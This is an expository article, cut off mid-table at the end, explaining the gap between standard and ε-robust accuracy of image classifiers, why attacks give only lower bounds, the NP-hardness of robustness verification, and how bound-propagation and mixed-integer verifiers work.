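# Why the gap between standard accuracy and ε-robust accuracy is hard to measure

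## What are standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap between them?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and returns a word such as "cat" or "truck". Developers mostly build classifiers by training a program, today usually a neural network. They adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels that people have given to a large collection of examples. They then run the program on a test set, a separate collection of labelled examples not used in training, and calculate the share of correct answers.

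A classifier that labels most images correctly can still fail when someone deliberately alters them. More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that they could make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, but 0% when an adversary can alter each image slightly.

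A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every alteration up to a set size. Training against adversarial examples narrows the gap between the two but does not close it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the published results of 98 networks trained this way and found 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a gap of 34 points.

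The robust accuracy of 53.44% is less reliable than the standard accuracy of 87.49%. It is measured with attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples, and a failed search does not prove that none exist. A better search could lower the robust accuracy and widen the gap. Standard accuracy doesn't have this problem, because running the classifier once on a test image shows whether its answer for that image is correct.

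### Perturbations, norms and balls

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here x is the list, y is its correct label and f(x) is the label the classifier returns. A perturbation is another list of the same length, which the adversary adds to x entry by entry. The adversary changes only the inputs to a trained classifier. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a defence against one kind of adversary may not work against the other.

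A norm makes "slightly" precise by measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change the perturbation makes to any entry of x. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose x has 100 entries. A perturbation that changes every entry by 0.1 has ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 1. A perturbation that changes only one entry, by 1, also has ℓ2 norm 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is 1, ten times that of the first perturbation.

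The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in a chosen norm. It is round in the ℓ2 norm and a box in the ℓ∞ norm. A few radii are customary. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8.

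Neither of the two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full eight steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the round ball of radius 0.5. Changing one colour value by 0.5 stays within the round ball but goes well outside the box. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the norm and the radius.

### The definitions and the identity for the gap

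Both accuracies are probabilities, and what is random in them is the pair (x, y). It comes from the data distribution, the rule that fixes how likely each input is to turn up and with which label. For a classifier f:

standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

ε-robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x ]

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the same two definitions in terms of error, which is one minus the corresponding accuracy.

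The ε-robust accuracy combines a worst case with an average. An input x counts as a failure if even one of the infinitely many points x′ in the ball around it is labelled wrongly. These results are then averaged over inputs x drawn from the data distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a robust classifier has to be stable around typical data, but not throughout the whole input space. An image classifier can behave erratically on random noise without lowering its robust accuracy, provided that random noise almost never appears as an input.

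An adversarial example is an x′ in the ε-ball around x with f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label of x. This definition assumes that y is the correct label for every point in the ball. Croce and colleagues rely on radii small enough for that to hold.

Now subtract. Since x lies in its own ball, a classifier that is right on the whole ball is right on x. Every input that counts towards the robust accuracy thus counts towards the standard accuracy as well. What remains after the subtraction is the inputs on which the classifier is right at the centre and wrong somewhere else in the ball:

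gap = standard accuracy − ε-robust accuracy = P[ f(x) = y, and f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within distance ε of x ]

The gap is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but the ball around that input contains an adversarial example. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives the same identity in terms of errors. It splits the robust error into the natural error, which is one minus the standard accuracy, and a "boundary error", which equals the gap. The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels x correctly but x lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. The paper works with two labels, but the subtraction above holds for any number of labels.

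Because the gap is a probability, it cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed the standard accuracy, which it reaches when every correctly labelled input has an adversarial example nearby, as with the network that has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. For a fixed classifier and norm, the gap cannot shrink as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one and standard accuracy does not depend on ε. At ε = 0 the ball is the single point x, so the gap is zero. If an experimenter finds fewer adversarial examples at a larger radius, on the same classifier and inputs, the search has failed somewhere.

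A small gap doesn't by itself mean that a classifier is good. One example from Zhang and colleagues includes a classifier that labels every input positive, on data that is half positive. No perturbation can change its output, so its gap is zero, but it is wrong half the time.

The word "gap" has a second use in this literature. Bunzel uses "accuracy gap" to mean the accuracy of a network trained for robustness minus the accuracy of an ordinary network, both measured on clean images. For the 98 networks mentioned above, this gap averages −12.01 points against the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which is an estimate of how much robust training lowers standard accuracy. The difference between the networks' own standard and robust accuracies averages 34 points and estimates how often they are still open to attack.

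### Population values and test-set values

The probabilities so far are population values, meaning that they are taken over the entire data distribution. An experimenter with a test set of n labelled examples can at best compute test-set values: the share of the n examples that the classifier labels correctly, the share for which it is correct throughout the ball, and the difference between those shares. The identity and its consequences also hold for test-set values, because the argument applies to each example separately.

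Many papers define robust accuracy directly on the test set. Croce and colleagues call it a fraction of datapoints, and Salvatore and colleagues a fraction of test images. This convention is fine, but it hides the step of estimating the population value from the test set. A second test set from the same distribution would contain other images and would generally give a somewhat different fraction. Knowing exactly which test images the model classifies robustly would determine the test-set value, but the population value would still have to be estimated.

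### A case that a short calculation settles

For some classifiers, none of this is hard. Schmidt and colleagues introduced a family of them in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and this example uses a small member of that family. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x have 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. The classifier adds up the coordinates and returns the sign of the sum.

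Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. One coordinate is poor evidence about the label, since its sign agrees with y with probability Φ(0.2), about 58%. The sum is much better evidence. When y = +1, the means add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20 and the variances add up to 100, so the sum has a standard deviation of 10. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, which means less than two standard deviations below its mean. Standard accuracy is therefore Φ(2), about 97.7%. By symmetry, it is the same when y = −1.

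An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can shift every coordinate by up to 0.1. When y = +1, the adversary wants the sum as low as possible, and the most it can lower the sum is 100 × 0.1 = 10, by lowering every coordinate by 0.1. It is therefore enough to check this one worst-case point instead of the infinitely many points x′ in the ball, and the classifier is right on the whole ball exactly when the original sum is above 10. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean of 20, so robust accuracy is Φ(1), about 84.1%.

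The gap is Φ(2) − Φ(1), about 13.6 percentage points. For y = +1, it comes from inputs whose sum lies between 0 and 10. The classifier labels these inputs correctly, but the worst shift makes their sum negative.

Shifting each coordinate by only a tenth of the noise has a large effect because the shifts add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that when a classifier computes a weighted sum, many tiny changes that all push the sum the same way produce one large change. Here the adversary's shift in the sum grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the noise in the sum grows only with the square root of that number. If each coordinate moved by 0.1 up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the sum would typically move by about 1 instead of 10.

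The same reasoning works at any ℓ∞ radius ε. The sum can fall by up to 100ε, so the robust accuracy is Φ(2 − 10ε), and the gap widens as ε grows.

| ℓ∞ radius ε | Largest possible fall in the sum | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.7% | 0 points |
| 0.05 | 5 | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 84.1% | 13.6 points |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50.0% | 47.7 points |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15.9% | 81.9 points |

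Other norms and other weights need only a small change. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, prove a general formula for two classes with normally distributed inputs. Let the classifier take the sign of a weighted sum with weights θ, let the class means be μ and −μ, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, and let the adversary have radius ε in an ℓp norm. Then

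ε-robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖q) / ‖Σ^(1/2) θ‖2 ), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The term ⟨μ, θ⟩ is the mean of the weighted sum when y = +1, which is 20 in the example. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, here 10. The factor ‖θ‖q is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the sum. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, and ‖θ‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights, 100. For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2, and ‖θ‖2 is 10. An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 therefore lowers the sum by at most 1, so the robust accuracy is Φ(1.9), about 97.1%, and the gap is 0.6 points. With the same classifier, data and radius of 0.1, the gap was 13.6 points under the ℓ∞ norm.

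### What made the calculation possible

In this calculation, we knew the data distribution, so we could use values of Φ instead of a test set. We also had a formula for the worst perturbation, so we could check that one perturbation instead of searching the ball. It helps to drop these two assumptions one at a time.

Suppose someone runs the summing classifier on real measurements with an unknown distribution. Checking whether the sum clears the threshold of 10 on the correct side is still easy and gives a definite answer for every test example, so the only remaining uncertainty is how well the test set represents its source. Now suppose the distribution is normal again, but a deep neural network replaces the sum. We can draw unlimited fresh examples and so measure standard accuracy to any precision. But we can no longer infer anything definite about the rest of the ball from a correct answer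 at x, and each new example adds another ball throughout which the network must be checked.

Neither fact holds for image classifiers. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, and Zhang and colleagues treat the distribution as unknown even in a theoretical paper. A deep network's output is also not the sign of one weighted sum, so its worst perturbation can't simply be read off the weights. Croce and colleagues say that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and in practice they and Salvatore and colleagues use attacks instead.

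Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, gave an early and clear account of what is lost in that substitution. They define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. A test that finds n failures shows that there are at least n, but security requires knowing that there are at most n, which no amount of testing can show. They observe that a model that resists one quick attack may still fail against a slower, more thorough one. Attacks on a test set therefore give only a lower bound on the gap. An upper bound requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a ball contains no adversarial example.

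The same article presents CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, and claims that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the article's own argument, high accuracy shows only that this attack failed.

Their remark that the models of the day were "so easily broken" that testing sufficed has held up better. For the network at 94.78% and 0%, the attacks produced an adversarial example for every test image that the network had labelled correctly. Each example proves that the network is not robust on that image, so the test-set gap is exactly 94.78 points. The gap becomes uncertain once the attacks fail on some images, because those images may still have adversarial examples that the search missed.

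Goodfellow and Papernot also noted a limit of verification. The verifiers they discuss check the neighbourhood of one given point x, and nobody can list in advance all the points x that a classifier will have to classify.

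## Why is robustness at one input harder to check than the prediction there?

Running a classifier once on a test image shows whether it labels that image correctly. To check robustness at that image, an experimenter has to determine whether the classifier labels every image in the surrounding ε-ball correctly, and each run tests only one of them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 the adversary can move each one independently by up to eight whole steps in either direction. Each value then has up to 17 possibilities, including the original, so the ball holds up to 17^3072 images, about 10^3780. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room to move, but even an all-black image, whose values can only rise, has 9^3072 images in its ball, about 10^2931. A computer that had run the classifier a billion billion times a second since the Big Bang would have checked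 fewer than 10^36 images.

Robustness is hard to check when we don't know which point in the ball is the worst. The size of the ball alone doesn't make it hard. The ball around an input to the summing classifier had infinitely many points, but we could check robustness with one subtraction because we knew which point was the worst.

### Why random perturbations rarely find adversarial examples

Sampling the ball is a poor test of robustness. This means adding random noise to the image a few thousand times and checking whether the label ever changes. For example, the summing classifier correctly labels a +1 input whose 100 coordinates add up to 5, but an adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can lower the sum by 10, to −5. The classifier is therefore not robust at this input, but random noise is very unlikely to reveal that.

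Now suppose the experimenter moves each coordinate up or down by 0.1 at random, which typically changes the sum by only about 1. The sum falls below zero only if at least 76 of the 100 coordinates move down, which happens about once in 11 million tries. After 2,000 tries, the experimenter would almost certainly have found no adversarial example, even though one is easy to write down.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a more general version. Suppose the decision boundary near x is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance d, and the experimenter draws perturbations uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r, where r is at least d. If x has n entries, then

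P[ a random perturbation crosses the boundary ] ≤ ½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and noise with five times the radius needed, the bound is about 3 × 10^−28. It is this small because a random perturbation spreads its length over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. The perturbation typically moves about 1/55 of its length (1/√3072) in that direction.

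The bound depends on x lying some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also construct an example in which the two classes touch, so typical inputs get closer to the boundary as n grows. In this example, random noise of a fixed size changes a steady share of the labels however large n is. Sampling therefore works for inputs that are already almost misclassified, where it is least needed.

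The same paper measures the effect on trained networks. The experimenters split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small network to tell each pair apart. They then attacked each test image that the network labelled correctly. The attack computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the network's error fastest, then moves the image in that direction in small steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 5, until the network's label changes. Depending on the pair, the attack changed the label of between 70% and almost 100% of these images. The average length of the successful perturbations ranged from 0.35 to 1.47.

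They then took only the images on which the attack had succeeded and added 2,000 random perturbations to each, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the attack's successful perturbation for that image. An image counted as found if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label. The medians below are for the nine of the 45 class pairs that are neighbours in the dataset's numbering.

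| Radius of the noise relative to the attack | Broken test images that noise also broke, median of nine pairs | Range over all 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0.06% | 0 to 0.26% |
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0 to 1.47% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 0.10 to 16.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 4.73 to 58.79% |

Every image in the first row has an adversarial example within the sampled radius, but 2,000 random draws found none for at least 99.7% of them. An experimenter who relied on sampling would have reported a gap close to zero, even though a one-direction attack fools these networks on most images.

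The rows for larger noise are harder to interpret. At ten times the attack's length, the noise can push pixel values far outside the valid range, and the experimenters did not clip them back before running the network. The rates are also much higher than the bound for a flat boundary allows, since at five times the distance 2,000 draws should almost never succeed. Real boundaries may curve towards the image. The attack also searches only one direction, so the boundary may be closer than the attack found, which would make the noise larger relative to the true distance than the table indicates.

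Random noise was even less effective at changing labels on larger images. Sutton and colleagues tested two ready-made ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 150,528 numbers each. The attack changed the labels of 94.2% and 97.07% of the images that the networks had labelled correctly. Random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation changed the labels of only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images on which the attack had succeeded. Accuracy under random noise can be useful in itself, but it can't substitute for robust accuracy.

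### What a network's behaviour at the centre leaves open

The gradient attack succeeds where noise fails because it uses the network's weights to choose a direction. For the summing classifier, the gradient points exactly towards the worst perturbation. For a deep network, the gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to x, and the network can behave quite differently further away.

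The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear functions, without which it would compute just one large weighted sum. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies this function.

A single ReLU can make the gradient at an input useless for finding a nearby input that gets the wrong label. Suppose the input is one number z, the classifier returns the sign of the score 1 − 20 × ReLU(z − 0.9), and the ball around z = 0 runs from −1 to 1. The ReLU outputs 0 until z passes 0.9, so the score stays at exactly 1 until then. The gradient at the centre is therefore zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But at z = 1 the score is −1, and the label is wrong. A classifier whose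 score is 1 everywhere has the same prediction and gradient at the centre, so nobody could tell the two classifiers apart from those values alone.

If we knew whether each ReLU was on (passing its input through) or off (returning 0), the network would reduce to weighted sums. Finding an adversarial example with that on-off pattern would then be a linear program in the ℓ∞ norm, which computers can solve efficiently. But m ReLUs have up to 2^m patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. The paper reports that the standard way of encoding a network for a logic solver can make the solver check every pattern, and that this blow-up occurs in practice as well as in theory. The Reluplex program delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, but it may still face exponentially many cases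 at worst, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes.

The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, not the number of images in the ball. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a computer can settle this kind of question in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. This holds even though the ball contains infinitely many real-valued inputs.

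### NP, coNP and a logical formula written as a network

A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can check robustness efficiently for every network.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is in NP, because the example itself is the proof and one run of the classifier checks it. Deciding whether the classifier is robust on the whole ball is in coNP, the class in which every "no" has such a proof, because an adversarial example proves that the answer is no.

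NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, because every problem in NP can be translated into any of them in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers expect that none exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output satisfying given linear conditions. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that a narrower problem is also NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a ReLU classifier, an input and a radius, whether some point in the ball around the input gets a different label from the input itself. If the input is correctly labelled, such a point is an adversarial example. The result holds for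 ℓ∞ balls and other ℓp norms, with inputs stored to a fixed precision, as digital images are. Proving that no adversarial example exists is therefore coNP-complete.

The proof works by writing a logical formula as a network. The formula comes from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

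Let each variable be one input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues build the logic from simple arithmetic:

- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "p or q or r" is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). If all three are 0, this gives 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is exactly 1.
- "And" is the sum of the clause results, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied.

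This construction would fail if inputs could lie strictly between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs an extra part to detect fractional inputs. For each input x, it can compute ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), which for x between 0 and 1 reaches its maximum of 0.1 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

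To turn the formula into a question about robustness, we take the input whose entries are all 0.5 and give the adversary an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, so the ball contains every combination of values between 0 and 1. We multiply each fraction detector's output by 10, which makes its maximum 1, and add these outputs to the clause results. The total can reach the number of clauses plus the number of variables only at a true-false assignment that satisfies the formula. The classifier returns one label if the total reaches that number and a second label otherwise. At the centre, every detector outputs 0, so the classifier returns the second label. An adversarial example in this ball is therefore exactly a solution to the formula, and a fast method that always found one when it existed would solve 3-SAT.

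In the original proof, Katz and colleagues accepted any detector output from 0 to 0.1 (for the constant used here). Since the output at x = 0.5 is 0, this did not rule out fractions. Sälzer and Lange identify and repair this error. They also fill a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. A solution made of real numbers might need too many digits to count as a short proof, but they show that whenever a solution exists, a short one does too. The 2017 conclusion still holds, and they strengthen it by showing that the general problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

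The coNP result also implies that a robust point may have no short proof of its robustness, although a point that is not robust always has a short proof of that fact. If every robust point had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. A verifier can therefore run for a very long time on a robust point even if it is well designed.

### Is it easier to find the distance approximately?

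An experimenter could settle for an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, with a guaranteed bound on the estimate's error. If the distance were guaranteed to be above ε, the experimenter would know that the model is robust at that input.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, show that approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example can also be hard. Let r₀ be the true distance, and let r be a smaller distance within which an algorithm guarantees that there is no adversarial example. The ratio r₀/r measures the quality of the guarantee, and a perfect guarantee would have a ratio of 1. They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this ratio within about ln n on every ReLU network with n neurons. Their proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering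 a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, which was already known to be hard to approximate.

When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. But the theorem describes how the ratio behaves as networks grow, so it doesn't give a factor for any particular network. It also covers only the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the entries, and not the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls used in the usual benchmarks.

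Finding the most damaging perturbation, instead of the nearest one, is also hard. Attacks commonly try to maximise the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that computing the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The paper credits the argument essentially to Katz and colleagues.

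### What worst-case hardness does not show

All these theorems are about the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a method that is fast and correct on every ReLU network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to check. The network in the proof was built to encode a formula, and nobody would get it by training on photographs. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and that average-case proofs are still very difficult to obtain.

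Finding adversarial examples is often easy in practice. The problem is NP-complete in general, but that doesn't rule out an attack that nearly always succeeds. The simple attack that Sutton and colleagues used succeeded on most of the images it was tried on, and stronger attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on the network whose standard accuracy was 94.78%.

Proofs can also be easy. If the ball is so small that no ReLU changes state inside it, there is only one on-off pattern to check. As the ball grows, more ReLUs can be either on or off, and the number of cases rises. Katz and colleagues timed their program on five inputs to one of the collision-avoidance networks, at five radii each. For one input, it proved robustness at the smallest radius in 6 seconds and at the largest in 14,560 seconds, about four hours. For another, the proofs at the same two radii took 1 second and 863 seconds.

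Weng and colleagues proved a theorem that rules out good guarantees in general, but they also built fast algorithms that came within a factor of two or three of the exact distance on small networks. So we can't work out from the theorems how often verifiers succeed on networks of useful size, and have to find out by experiment.

### Three verdicts on a correctly labelled point

A classifier is either robust at a given point or not, but an experimenter needs a third verdict, "unknown", for points where neither has been established.

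| Verdict | What the experimenter has | Does the point count towards the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | An adversarial example in the ball | Yes |
| Proved robust | A verifier's proof that the ball contains none | No |
| Unresolved | Neither | Unknown |

Whether an input is robust depends on the radius as well as the input. Katz and colleagues proved that one of their five inputs was robust at a radius of 0.025, and therefore at every smaller radius. They also found that it was not robust at 0.05, which rules out robustness at every larger radius. The nearest adversarial example therefore lies somewhere between those two distances, and determining whether the input is robust at 0.04 would take another search or proof.

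Robustness only needs to be checked at correctly classified points, because a misclassified point adds nothing to the gap. Each correctly classified point whose robustness is unresolved adds 1/n to the uncertainty in the test-set gap, where n is the number of test images. If 1,000 such points are unresolved in a test set of 10,000, the gap is uncertain by ten percentage points.

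## How much of a test set can be verified?

For some small networks, a verifier can resolve every image in a test set of 10,000, either by finding an adversarial example or by proving that none exists within ε. For other networks, it may prove robustness for almost no images. The training method often matters more than the network's size.

### Bounding the margin

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Its margin at an input is the correct label's score minus the highest of the other scores. If the margin is positive everywhere in the ball, the classifier is robust there. A verifier can prove this by computing a lower bound, a number that the margin can't fall below anywhere in the ball, and showing that it is positive.

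Suppose the input is one number x, the ball runs from −1 to 1, and the network computes

margin = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

Interval bound propagation gives a bound with the least computation. It calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8, ReLU(x − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.8. The smallest value of the first ReLU and the largest value of the second give a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3.

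This negative bound doesn't prove robustness. It doesn't reveal an adversarial example either, because no single x produces both values. The first ReLU returns 0 only when x is 0 or less, and the second returns 0.8 only when x is 1.

To find the true minimum, the verifier can split the ball at 0 and 0.2, where the two ReLUs switch on. The margin is linear on each piece.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.2) | Margin | Lowest margin |
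|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.2 | on | off | 0.5 + x | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 1 | on | on | 0.5 + x − (x − 0.2) = 0.7 | 0.7 |

The margin never falls below 0.5, so the classifier is robust on the whole ball. In the last row, the verifier has to simplify the formula before bounding it. Bounding the two ReLUs separately on that piece would still give a lower bound of only 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness.

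A deep network can have far too many on-off patterns to check them all, so a practical verifier needs better bounds so that it rarely has to split on an undecided ReLU. A ReLU is undecided if its input is negative at some points in the ball and positive at others.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Interval bounds are loose because they discard how each unit depends on x. Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

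In the example, the upper line gives ReLU(x − 0.2) ≤ 0.4x + 0.4, and the lower line gives ReLU(x) ≥ αx. Substituting both into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.1 + (α − 0.4)x

With α = 0, the right-hand side falls to −0.3 at x = 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.4, the x cancels and the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. This proves robustness without splitting, although 0.1 is well below the true minimum of 0.5. The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

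If we replace the 0.5 in the margin with 0.3, the true minimum is 0.3, but the best linear bound drops to −0.1, so the verifier has to split at 0. To the left of 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is exactly 0.3. To the right, the first ReLU equals x and the second is at most 0.8x, so the margin is at least 0.3 + 0.2x. Both pieces have positive bounds, so the verifier doesn't need to split at 0.2 as well.

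In branch and bound, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the ball into a part where that ReLU is off and a part where it is on, and bounds the margin on each. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest. When a part has no undecided ReLUs left, a linear program finds the exact minimum margin there. If that minimum is negative, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example.

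A complete verifier can keep running until it has settled every part of the problem. An incomplete verifier stops after computing its bounds and may return no answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, but its user can settle more of them by allowing more time.

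Stopping early can leave much of a network's robustness unproven. On small networks for recognising handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example with the distances that incomplete verifiers could guarantee. On average over 100 images, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance. An incomplete verifier might therefore prove robustness only up to a radius of 0.05 for a network that is robust up to 0.1.

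### Writing a ReLU with a variable that is 0 or 1

A verifier can also hand the search to a general-purpose solver by writing the network as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear formula subject to linear conditions, and some of its variables may take only whole-number values. For an undecided ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

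y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the second and third conditions force y to be 0, and the first then requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the first and fourth conditions force y to equal z, and the second then requires z to be at least 0. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, with a indicating whether it is on. A ReLU that is always on or always off in the ball doesn't need this variable.

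The solver first relaxes the problem into an ordinary linear program by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. The minimum of this program is a lower bound on the margin. For the example with 0.5, the bound is 0.1, the same as the best pair of lines gives. If the bound is negative, the solver creates two branches, one with a chosen a fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and continues from there.

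The relaxation is as tight as possible for a ReLU whose input is one number, but each unit in a real network first takes a weighted sum of many numbers. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the relaxation can then be much looser than necessary. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each allowed to range from −0.1 to 0.1, and half of them are 0.1 and half −0.1. The sum is 0, so the ReLU returns 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 5. The tightest possible linear conditions would allow only 0 for these inputs. The paper derives these tighter conditions and reports that adding some of them can speed up a commercial solver by orders of magnitude on digit-recognition networks.

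### The first exact gaps for a whole test set

Tjeng and colleagues used the mixed-integer encoding to make what they describe as the first exact measurements of robust accuracy on MNIST. This dataset contains small grey images of handwritten digits, including 10,000 test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an altered image was valid only if its pixels stayed within that range.

For each image, their program first computed the range of every unit by interval arithmetic. If that left a unit's sign undetermined, the program solved linear programs to tighten the range, stopping once the sign was determined. It then ruled out every label whose highest possible score was below another label's lowest possible score. Finally, the solver searched for an adversarial example among the remaining possibilities, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

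The program settled all 10,000 images for five networks. Four share a convolutional design, in which small filters scan the image, but each was trained for a different radius. The fifth has two fully connected layers of 200 ReLUs each. In the table, the gap is the robust error minus the standard error. The column for earlier proofs shows the largest gap consistent with the best previous verifier's results.

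| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Standard error | Exact robust error | Exact gap | Largest gap allowed by earlier proofs | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 2.49 points | 3.93 points | 3.52 s |
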